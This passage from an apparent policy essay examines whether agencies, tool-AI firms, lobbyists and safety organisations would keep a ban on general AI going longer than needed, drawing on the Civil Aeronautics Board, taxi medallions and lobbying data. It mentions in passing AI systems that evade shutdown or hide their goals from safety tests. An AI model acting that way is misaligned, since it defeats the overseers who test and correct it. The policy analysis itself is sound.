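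Age and politics both affect an agency's risk of being closed. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency is created. They argue that politicians need time to learn how an agency performs, and that closing one is expensive because the government has to compensate staff, move programs and sometimes make concessions to the agency's supporters in Congress. In Lewis's data, the yearly risk was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. Agencies created by statute faced roughly half the risk of those created by executive action. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have the protection of a statute, but its risk could easily peak just after the next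 presidential election.

The studies differ on whether end dates make agencies more likely to be terminated. Lewis's estimates imply that agencies designed to be temporary faced nearly four times the yearly risk of termination that other agencies did. Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, but only 11 of their organisations had a sunset clause. They suggest that a clause might even protect an agency for a while, because its opponents see no point in attacking something that is about to end.

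These counts are weak evidence of whether agencies defend their rules. After an agency is abolished, its staff may go on enforcing the same rule elsewhere in government, and an agency that survives may have given up its main rule years earlier.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 the federal government decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. The Civil Aeronautics Board took over these powers in 1940. According to the Cato Institute's *Deregulating the Airlines*, the airlines had been the main lobbyists for creating the Board. The Board kept new competitors off the main routes for decades, and took eight years to let Continental Airlines fly between Denver and San Diego. Robson, a later chairman, described that case in *Airline Deregulation* as the process at its worst.

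Economists had criticised these controls since 1949. In 1965 Michael Levine, a law professor, showed that fares on flights within California, which the Board did not control, were about half those on interstate routes of similar length. Interstate airlines could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often, which left about half their seats empty in the early 1970s.

Some of the Board's own staff had also lost faith in the rules. According to the Hoover Institution, J. Michael Roach, a lawyer at the Board, had to write the reasons for awarding a route after the Board had picked the airline. Roach invented some, and the Board published them without changing a word. In July 1975 a staff study under Roy Pulsifer, a senior official, recommended abolishing the controls on routes and fares within three to five years.

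At Senator Edward Kennedy's 1975 hearings on the Board, the only witnesses who defended the existing system came from the airlines and the Board itself. But John Robson, whom President Ford had just made chairman, began to loosen the rules and in 1976 told the Senate that the Board favoured giving up much of its power. Robson had arrived without strong views on airlines, and later explained that "you don't get a chance to change things very significantly very often". President Carter then appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist, who went much further. Before Congress changed the law, the Board had let charter companies compete with the regulated airlines and allowed American Airlines to cut some fares by up to 45% (Navasarkian, 2022, *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*).

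The Airline Deregulation Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in October 1978, removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in steps. The Board's control of domestic routes ended on 31 December 1981 and its control of domestic fares a year later. In the meantime, it could no longer reject most fare cuts of up to 50% as too low, and anyone who objected to a low fare had to prove that it was too low. The Board would close on 1 January 1985 unless Congress voted to keep it. A year before that date, the Board had to give Congress a detailed opinion on whether the public still needed the agency.

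The closure took a lot of work. In October 1979 the Board set up six task forces, five to transfer duties and staff to other agencies and one to abolish the rest. GAO's *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) warned that the 1978 law had overlooked many duties. For example, the rules on compensating passengers bumped from full flights would expire with the fare controls unless the Board rewrote them. The law barred the Federal Trade Commission from regulating airlines, although it seemed the obvious agency to take over the Board's consumer work. The *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* moved most of the remaining duties, and the staff who performed them, to the Department of Transportation less than three months before the Board closed.

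Another sunset clause in the 1978 law failed. Congress guaranteed flights to small towns for ten years, with subsidies where necessary, then extended the guarantee in 1987 and later made it permanent. The guarantee lasted longer than the Board, probably because every small airport had a senator to defend it.

### Conditions behind the closure

Political scientists had expected the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airlines and their allies in Congress to protect one another. *The Politics of Deregulation* (Derthick and Quirk, 1985) tried to explain why they did not. According to McDonnell's summary of the book in *What caused airline deregulation*, politicians used public hearings to expose agencies that protected the industry, and reformers then took charge of those agencies. The airlines were also divided. United, the largest, endorsed deregulation in 1975 because the Board had given it almost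 no new routes for eight years.

The Board's leaders asked for less power and a smaller agency, which contradicts a simple version of Niskanen's theory. Reputation explains their behavior better. Economists and senators had made the Board look foolish, and Robson and Kahn could win respect by dismantling it. Neither had spent a career there or planned to stay, so its survival mattered less to them than to its permanent staff. A regulator that promoted its leaders from within might have fought harder to survive.

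Two other conditions would be difficult to reproduce with AI. California had shown what flying was like without the Board's controls, but a worldwide ban on general AI would leave no place without the ban for comparison. Closing the Board also left safety regulation in place, because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was responsible for it. A ban on general AI would itself be the safety rule, so repealing it would remove that protection.

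Ford and Carter both chose chairmen who relaxed the Board's rules before Congress acted. A president who wanted faster AI development could use the same method to end an AI ban too early.

### What the proposed AI agencies would lose

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give its new department much to do besides enforcing the ban. In their summary, Sanders and Casar list monitoring advanced systems at every stage and supervising both the removal of dangerous capabilities (such as the ability to evade shutdown) and the destruction of any superintelligence. If Congress repealed the permanent ban, only the duty to supervise that destruction would clearly disappear, since advanced systems would still need monitoring, perhaps more than before.

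The department would therefore have little financial reason to defend the ban. It would have more reason to end the temporary pause, because licensing could then begin and would probably bring in more staff. It would probably defend the licensing rule hardest, and that rule has no end date. Its staff might still support the ban out of conviction, since people who think superintelligence could kill everyone would be especially keen to work there. Altshuler recounts the legal scholar Louis Jaffe's argument that regulators tend to favour regulation even more than they favour the industry.

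The international body in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would depend far more on its restrictions. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors find existing AI chips, track new ones and check whether the chips are running old models or training new ones. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. Hardly any of this would be necessary if governments lifted all the limits, although they might keep a smaller staff to track chips in case they had to restore the limits.

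Contractors would also have a stake in the ban, because they could earn steady money from building tamper-resistant monitoring equipment, running the approved data centers or testing models for the inspectors. Neither the contractors nor the inspectors would have a vote, because the United States and China would control the decision, but the inspectors could influence it through what they knew. Their technical staff could prolong the ban without arguing for it if they reported suspicious results prominently and left reassuring ones to an appendix.

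International inspection agencies do not always control how long they stay open. United Nations weapons inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, but their organisation remained in New York until the Security Council ended its mandate in June 2007. It stayed open that long mainly because Council members disagreed about how to end the investigation of Iraq's weapons.

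### Agencies too close to developers

An AI regulator might also defend its rules too weakly. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

This kind of closeness is hard to avoid in AI. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them or hope to. The regulator would also need the companies' cooperation to understand a new system quickly. Staff who expected a job offer after the ban ended would have a personal reason to think it could end soon. Requiring them to wait a long time before joining a developer would help, but would also make them harder to recruit.

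The agency would still need expert engineers, especially near its end, to judge whether a laboratory's safety tests are sound, raise the limits in the right order and notice when a newly legal system behaves oddly. If its best engineers left during its last year, the remaining staff would have to make the riskiest decisions. Losing some experts was less dangerous for the airline regulator because a badly judged fare would not endanger lives.

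### Reducing the agency's stake

Lawmakers could give enforcement and review to different bodies. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and created a separate safety regulator. For an AI ban, the enforcing agency would supply data and testify, while another body would judge whether the danger had passed. This works only if the reviewers write their own tests, which health officials did not do for cannabis for decades. The reviewers would also need their own engineers, or they would have to rely on the enforcers to interpret the evidence.

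Giving the agency work that outlasts the ban would make its staff less afraid of losing their jobs. It could investigate accidents involving tool AI or test systems that hospitals want to buy. But the permanent agency would be larger, and Wilson's theory suggests that an agency with many tasks may neglect those its staff do not see as part of its mission. It could focus on handling thousands of ordinary complaints and neglect preventing a rare catastrophe.

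Limiting how long staff can serve would weaken their attachment to the rules they enforce without ending the agency. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons generally employs its staff for no more than seven years. Few of them therefore depend on the treaty for their whole career, but the organisation must keep training new inspectors.

Setting an end date for the agency worked for the Civil Aeronautics Board, mainly because its rules ended first. If an AI regulator closed while the ban remained in force, nobody would be left to enforce the ban or judge whether it was safe to lift. The agency should therefore close a few years after the restriction ends, so that it could monitor the newly legal systems in the meantime. The law could name a successor for each remaining duty at the start, rather than in the last three months. It could also guarantee the engineers jobs with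 that successor and pay them a bonus for staying until the agency closed.

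## How firms selling permitted AI could come to defend a ban

Companies that supply a ban's inspectors would have an obvious reason to want the ban to continue. Companies that make the AI it still allows could have a bigger reason, because the ban would keep stronger products off the market. These AI companies might have had little interest in the ban when it began.

Suppose a company is considering building a narrow system that checks insurance claims, which would cost 80 to develop. The product will earn 120 if general AI stays banned, but only 20 if general AI is legal and can do the same work. Under the ban, the company would make a profit of 40. Without the ban, it would not build the product and would make nothing, so the ban is worth 40 to it. Once the company has spent the 80, it cannot get the money back and will earn either 120 or 20, so the ban is now worth 100 to it.

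If a successful lobbying campaign costs 60, the company would not pay to have general AI banned but would pay to keep the ban. It would pay to keep the ban even if the danger from general AI had disappeared in the meantime.

If a product costs *K* to build and earns *H* under the ban but only *L* without it, and *L* is less than *K*, the ban is worth *H* − *K* to the company before it invests and *H* − *L* afterwards. The increase, *K* − *L*, is what the company would lose on its investment if the ban ended. The ban doesn't gain value in this way if the product would cover its costs without it. For example, a system for reading mammograms that cost 80 and would earn 90 even in competition with general AI would be worth building anyway. If a ban raised its earnings to 120, the ban would be worth 30 to its maker both before and after the investment. Companies are therefore most likely to become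 attached to a ban when their products are worth building only because of it.

### Why a policy can outlast its reasons

Coate and Morris (1995) formalized this mechanism in *Policy Persistence*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1999. They thought the usual explanation, that interest groups form to defend a policy, was incomplete, because a group strong enough to keep a policy should also have been strong enough to get it adopted. A good explanation therefore has to show what the policy itself changed.

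In their model, a firm can earn *U* in an ordinary industry, or *P* in a favoured one while the policy lasts. Moving between the two costs *s*. The policy is worth *P* − *U* − *s* to a firm that has not moved and *P* − *U* + *s* to one that has, because the firm that moved has already paid to do so and would have to pay again to move back. The firm offers a politician money to keep the policy, and the politician weighs the money against the harm to the public. A politician who cared only about the public would always end a harmful policy, while one who cared only about money would always take the money. Some politicians in between would keep the policy if it already existed but would not introduce it.

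The model also implies that politicians who foresee that a temporary policy will persist may refuse to adopt it, even if everyone would gain from having it briefly. For example, a legislator who would accept three years without general AI might vote against a three-year ban for fear that it would last thirty years.

The model assumes that only the firm can lobby, and Coate and Morris acknowledge that their result depends on this. That assumption fits AI badly, because opponents of a ban would include some of the world's richest companies. Firms that benefit from a policy may also fail to defend it, because each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. Hundreds of small software companies would find this problem harder to overcome than three or four large ones.

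### Taxi licences, margarine and Sunday drinking

Tullock explained in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) why an industry may depend on protection that no longer makes it rich. New York taxi licences, called medallions, are the standard example. The city fixed their number in 1937, when one cost $10. The Manhattan Institute reported that the price rose by more than 2,700% between 1975 and 2013, and that one medallion sold for $1.26 million.

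Suppose a licence brings its holder an extra $10,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, buyers will pay up to $200,000 for it. The first owner, who got it for almost nothing, makes a large gain. The next owner pays the full price and earns no more than from any other investment, but would lose $200,000 if the city removed the limit on licences. Passengers keep paying for a gain that the first owner may have taken decades ago.

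A ban on general AI would not limit the number of companies making tool AI, so competition would erode much of their profit. But shareholders who paid prices that assumed a lasting ban would be in the same position as the second taxi owner. The comparison would be closer if regulators licensed only a few advanced models.

The medallion owners still lost, because Uber and similar companies got around the limit without getting it repealed. Living Economics describes a near collapse of the medallion market, in which lenders foreclosed on many loans.

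In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation, partly to suppress substitutes for their products. His example was butter producers and margarine. Dairy farmers urged Congress to tax margarine, which it did in 1886, and in 1902 Congress raised the tax on margarine coloured like butter to ten cents a pound. The federal tax lasted until 1950. By then cotton and soybean farmers, who supplied the oil for margarine, had become a strong lobby against the tax.

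The dairy farmers had also warned of fraud and risks to health, which made their case more respectable. In a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle named this kind of alliance after the supporters of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers wanted them because they sold alcohol illegally. The two groups did not have to cooperate. For AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely feared general AI, whatever other interests their organisations had. The bootleggers would be companies that sold what the ban allowed, and their support for the ban would not make the danger any less real.

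Yandle thought such coalitions weaken when a protective rule becomes a burden to the firms it protects. New technology made AT&T's telephone monopoly a burden because the monopoly came with limits that kept the company out of faster-growing businesses. Tool-AI companies might likewise turn against a ban once their own products became capable enough to count as general AI.

### The likely defenders of an AI ban

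Makers of narrow systems most closely match the company in the example, but many of them build their products on general models rented from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A ban that removed those models would hurt them. Companies that train their own small models for a single task would more clearly benefit.

The owners of already approved models might gain the most. If a law let them keep selling those models but stopped anyone from training better ones, they would face few new rivals, much like the holder of a rare exemption, and would save the cost of developing successors. Suppliers of monitoring and verification equipment would also have reason to defend the law.

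Some professions have already supported narrower restrictions. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, with the support of the state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers. The social workers had good reason to worry about patients, but the law also protects their jobs. Lawyers, accountants and translators could have similarly mixed motives for supporting a ban on general AI. Many belong to professional associations that could lobby for one.

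### What companies paid for in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 software and services companies had 1,448 lobbyists working on AI, about 30% of all AI lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce hired 91, more than any other client, followed by Microsoft, Meta, Intuit and Amazon. Intuit sells tax and accounting software that general AI might replace, but a count of lobbyists does not show what they asked for.

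Lobbying spending rose quickly in 2026. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's summary of Financial Times reporting, puts federal lobbying for the first half of the year at about $6.5 million for Google, $5 million for Microsoft, $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. The companies were trying to limit regulation and influence rules on data centers and advanced models. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Not all of this spending concerned AI, since Google, Microsoft and Meta lobby on many other subjects.

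Much more money went into the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups tied to the industry. Most of the spending came from two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules overriding state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. By April it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

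The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February. The company's stated aim was far short of a ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that it explained the gift as support for "flexible regulation" that would preserve AI's benefits.

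The political spending achieved less than its donors hoped. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put the two networks' spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. In one New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called in November.

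No maker of tool AI is publicly known to have lobbied for a ban on general AI. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill lists no company among its supporters. At least one company that sells an AI application has funded the other side. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website lists Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, among Leading the Future's donors. A company could have lobbied for a ban unnoticed, because federal lobbying reports list the bills and subjects discussed but not the side taken.

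This silence is stronger evidence against Stigler's theory than against Coate and Morris's. If industries usually seek rules that protect them, some tool-AI company should have sought a ban by now. But the company in the example had no reason to spend 60 to obtain a ban worth 40, and would start lobbying only after it had built its product. Without a ban, no company has yet made that kind of investment.

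### The leading companies and a slowdown

The companies that build general AI have come closest to an industry request for limits on it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown and asked the government to mediate or to waive antitrust law for some conversations about safety. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

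Others besides the Trump administration also suspected their motives. Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the idea a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant laboratories write the industry's rules. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request "a ruse". AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that four developers had already coordinated a slowdown that harmed their paying customers.

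A company that believed its technology was dangerous and one that wanted to keep out rivals could both ask for an exemption, but the terms would help to tell them apart. An exemption that let the leading companies set safety standards for everyone else would do a lot to protect them from competition, while one that expired after two years, required officials to be present and left smaller developers free to catch up would do little.

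Firms can also change their positions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in 2023 that the most capable systems should require a license. By early 2025 OpenAI had dropped the idea from its public advocacy, according to *The Influence Machine*.

### Companies that would want the ban lifted

According to the Campaign Legal Center, OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. Much of that value depends on selling more capable models. Coate and Morris's mechanism already favours these firms, because they and their suppliers have invested on the assumption that general AI will stay legal, and so have far more to lose from a ban than they would have had ten years ago.

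| Group | What it would gain from a ban | What it would lose | Position so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of narrow AI | Protection from general systems | General models on which many products depend | No known support for a ban; Perplexity funds the light-regulation side |
| Owners of approved models | Few new rivals | Sales of stronger models | Divided over regulation; some want a joint slowdown |
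| Monitoring and verification suppliers | A guaranteed market | Little | None known |
| Professions open to automation | Work and fees | Help from general AI | Some support bans in their own field |
| Chipmakers and data center builders | Some monitoring contracts | Customers for their largest projects | Nvidia lobbies heavily; no known support for a ban |
| Investors in general AI | Little | Much of their investment | Andreessen and Horowitz fund the light-regulation side |

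The largest laboratories have interests on both sides of this contest, and their choice could decide it. Suppose a laboratory earns 100 from its approved models under a ban, and lifting the ban would start a race in which the winner earns 300 and the others nothing. It would want the ban lifted only if it thought its chance of winning was better than one in three. A laboratory that was clearly ahead would lobby for repeal, while one that had fallen behind might prefer the ban.

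The balance of lobbying power would probably shift over time. When a ban began, the general AI developers would still have their engineers, money and angry investors, and the tool-AI companies would have built little that depended on the ban. Ten years later, the developers might have moved into other businesses, while the tool-AI companies had grown under the ban's protection. Lobbying is therefore more likely to end a ban too early in its first years and to prolong it needlessly later.

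### Making a ban easier to give up

Lawmakers could announce the end date before companies invest. If the company in the example puts the probability that the ban will last at *q*, it expects to earn 20 + 100*q*, which exceeds the cost of 80 only if *q* is above 0.6. A believable end date would keep *q* below that level, so the company would not build the product or acquire a stake in the ban. The public would also go without the product, even though tool AI is supposed to replace some of what a ban takes away.

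The company might also expect to get the end date extended. If a campaign costing 30 were sure to win an extension, the company could build the product, pay for the campaign and still make 10. An end date discourages this only if an extension would cost more than 40, so it would work badly if renewal were as easy as it was for British ministers' terrorism powers.

Where a regime licenses particular models, the government could auction the permits, so that the public would receive the money that New York's first medallion owners kept. But if the permits were permanent, every holder would be in Tullock's trap from the first day, because each would have paid the full price. Time limits solve most of this problem. At 5% interest, a permit worth $10,000 a year would sell for about $77,000 if it lasted ten years, compared with $200,000 if it were permanent, and the holder of a ten-year permit would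 have no claim after it expired.

Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, doubted that a city could phase out its taxi limits, and asked who would buy an asset certain to lose value. But people buy leases and patents at prices that allow for the end date. Kay's objection is stronger for existing owners who paid for a permanent licence, which is a reason to set the time limit at the start.

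Compensating the people who benefit from a restriction can stop them from blocking its repeal. In 2004 Congress abolished tobacco-growing quotas dating from the 1930s and paid quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years, funded by a levy on tobacco companies. If an AI ban were lifted, a levy on newly legal general AI could fund similar payments. Kay praised a Dublin plan to compensate existing taxi owners with new licences they could sell, but an Irish court struck it down in 2000. The government then opened the trade to newcomers, and many owners lost most of what they had paid for their licences.

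A promise of compensation also changes what companies build. If the company in the example knew that it would receive 60 whenever the ban ended, it could not lose money on its product, and would build it even if the ban had only months left. The government could avoid this by covering only investments made before a certain date. It should also be wary of paying companies to drop their support for a ban while general AI is still dangerous, since their lobbying might be the main opposition to lobbying by the companies waiting to build it.

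## Whether AI safety organisations have an interest in continued restriction

Suppose eight years into a ban on superintelligence, researchers announce that they can reliably control such systems, and legislators ask a well-known safety organisation whether to believe them. The organisation has 80 employees, most of whom have spent their careers finding ways for AI to escape control. Its donors give because they fear extinction. If it agrees that the danger has passed, the donations will probably stop, the employees' skills will lose much of their value, and journalists will stop calling. The employees can also honestly find fault with the new methods, because no set of tests covers everything. They could easily defend asking for two more years of research, and asking again when those two years are over.

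The usual charge against safety organisations is that people invent a danger for money. The version in this example is harder to dismiss because nobody in it lies.

### Who makes the charge

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison with Baptists and bootleggers to AI. He put professional safety researchers among the bootleggers, arguing that they are "paid to be doomers". Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, replied that Andreessen had a motive too, since enthusiasm about AI raises the value of AI companies.

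In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the firms it covers. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A month later Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors and the groups they fund (Fortune, 2025).

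Sacks relied on the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced the funding of hundreds of these groups to a few donors. Weiss-Blatt's *2023*, a review of that year in Techdirt, counted half a billion dollars in funding since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) objected that a documentary presented Tristan Harris as neutral, although his Center for Humane Technology had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for AI policy work and "messaging cohesion".

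Critics on the left and right repeated the charge in 2026. Ahmed's *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (2026) accused AI firms of using unproven warnings to restrict smaller rivals. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs the industry-backed group Build American AI, on a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". It also cites a Bull Moose Project report's claim that a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. That figure is several times what the foundation says it has given to AI safety in recent years, probably because it includes grants for other causes, such as global health.

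### How sincere people could all be wrong

These critics mostly offer grant totals and job titles, which do not show that anyone privately disbelieves the warnings. But hiring people who already believe the warnings could by itself make an organisation slow to notice evidence that the risks are lower than it thought.

Suppose 1,000 capable people study whether a danger has passed, and each has an 80% chance of being right. If it has passed, 200 will wrongly think it remains. Safety organisations will hire from those 200, and everyone they hire will be sincere. If the danger remains, they will hire from the 800 who think so. Their staff agree in both cases, so their agreement is not evidence that the danger remains. AI developers, by contrast, hire from people who think the danger is small or manageable.

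Funding also favours organisations that fear extinction from AI. A donor with this fear will choose applicants who share it, and an organisation that changes its mind may lose its grant and close.

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) mocks this arrangement by imagining well-paid "Drone Safety Researchers" who study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, and who all think it likely. The joke works because readers already know that dogs will not grow thumbs, but the same hiring would produce the same agreement about a real danger.

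An outsider would learn more by asking all 1,000 people. The closest equivalent is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, but the concern is plainly not just a result of whom safety organisations hire. The survey cannot show whether those organisations would notice if the danger passed.

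Officials can allow for a known bias. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the danger remains, and that a safety organisation would say it remains 99% of the time if it does and 80% of the time if it does not. If the organisation says the danger remains, their estimate should rise only to 55%. But if it says the danger has passed, their estimate should fall to about 5%, because the organisation would rarely say so if the danger remained.

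The same reasoning applies in reverse to a developer, whose reassurance is weak evidence of safety but whose warning is strong evidence of danger. The dispute about Anthropic matters because its warnings are strong evidence if they drive customers away, but much weaker evidence if they lead to rules that keep out its rivals, as Sacks believes.

### Organisations that met their goals

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and it became known by the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. It paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in a huge trial in 1954. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962.

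The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers and published *The Volunteers* in 1957, when success was already in sight. He used the term goal succession for an organisation's replacement of a goal it has achieved. Earlier scholars had more often described organisations that neglect their goals and come to care mainly about their own routines. Sills expected the foundation to adopt a new goal, partly because many volunteers already valued it for more than its work on polio. It took up birth defects and arthritis in 1958, and now works on the health of mothers and babies.

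The case supports the critics' belief that successful organisations look for reasons to continue. But the foundation paid for the vaccine that removed its original purpose, then used its local chapters and fundraising skills for a new cause, rather than insisting that polio was as dangerous as ever. An AI safety organisation that was good at testing software could make a similar move. One that had only campaigned for a ban would find it harder, and might end up like the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which kept opposing alcohol after the repeal of Prohibition in 1933 and lost much of its membership and prestige.

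Some campaigns do close once they achieve their goal. The Anti-Corn Law League dissolved in 1846, when Parliament voted to repeal the tariffs on grain, and Freedom to Marry shut down within a year of the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Both sought a legal change, so it was clear when they had won, but no single vote or ruling could show that superintelligence was safe. Both also wanted to end a restriction, so they are weak evidence of how groups that defend one would behave.

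DDT is a closer comparison. The Environmental Defense Fund grew out of a campaign against the insecticide in the 1960s, and the United States banned most uses in 1972. When the World Health Organization again began to promote spraying DDT inside houses to prevent malaria in 2006, the Fund endorsed the practice. By then it had large campaigns on other subjects, so it had little to lose. The biologists who asked for a pause on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 wanted to do the experiments themselves, and they helped to end the pause. An organisation's interest in continued restriction may therefore depend on what other work its staff could do and whether they would like to do the restricted work themselves.

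### Where the money comes from

Weiss-Blatt is right that safety funding is large and comes from few people, and it has grown quickly since the 2023 count. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will probably commit more than $1 billion in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the foundation, forecast that about $1 billion of its 2026 AI grants would come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. An organisation that offended this donor might struggle to replace the money.

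Much of the funding for AI safety organisations pays for research rather than campaigns for a ban. Researchers who study how to control advanced AI need advanced AI to study, and donors would see their work as less urgent if nobody were allowed to build it. These researchers therefore benefit financially when companies keep building powerful systems and people worry about them. Groups that mainly campaign for a ban have a different financial interest and smaller budgets.

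Persuading the public costs less than research. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that safety groups were paying YouTube creators to cover the subject, and that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a nonprofit close to the safety movement would fund coverage of AI. Someone who watched a sponsored video, read a funded article and heard from a funded expert might think three independent sources agreed.

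*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on elections by mid-October 2026, about a third of what Leading the Future, the industry's main network, had raised by April. But the industry's advantage was shrinking. Curi reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, and *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that the network's main fund had reported no new donations in the third quarter.

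The developers have far more money at stake than any of these sums. At recent valuations, a 1% fall in the value of either OpenAI or Anthropic would be about $10 billion, roughly ten times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

Many safety donors share that stake. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, were early investors in Anthropic. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only part of this would go to AI safety, but that part could still be much larger than present budgets.

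A ban on general AI would destroy much of the wealth held in AI company shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how safety funding would survive an 80% fall in the value of the leading companies. A donor with half their fortune in those companies would lose 40% of the total. Organisations that expect gifts from AI shareholders therefore have a financial reason to oppose a ban, or at least to avoid the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the safety movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them much. If Kokotajlo is right, the movement's funding is more likely to end a restriction too early than to prolong it.

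### Sacrifices and stated aims

Having a motive to make an argument does not make the argument wrong, as Andreessen acknowledged before turning to the arguments themselves. If a researcher demonstrates that a model can hide its goals from a safety test, anyone can repeat the demonstration, so the researcher's salary is irrelevant. The salary matters more when the researcher estimates the overall risk at 30%, because outsiders have to trust a judgment they cannot check.

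Many advocates have also acted against their financial interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander adds that Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic in September 2026, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, years before the company existed. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but not that they are right, and someone who has given up a fortune over a danger may find it especially painful to conclude that the danger was small.

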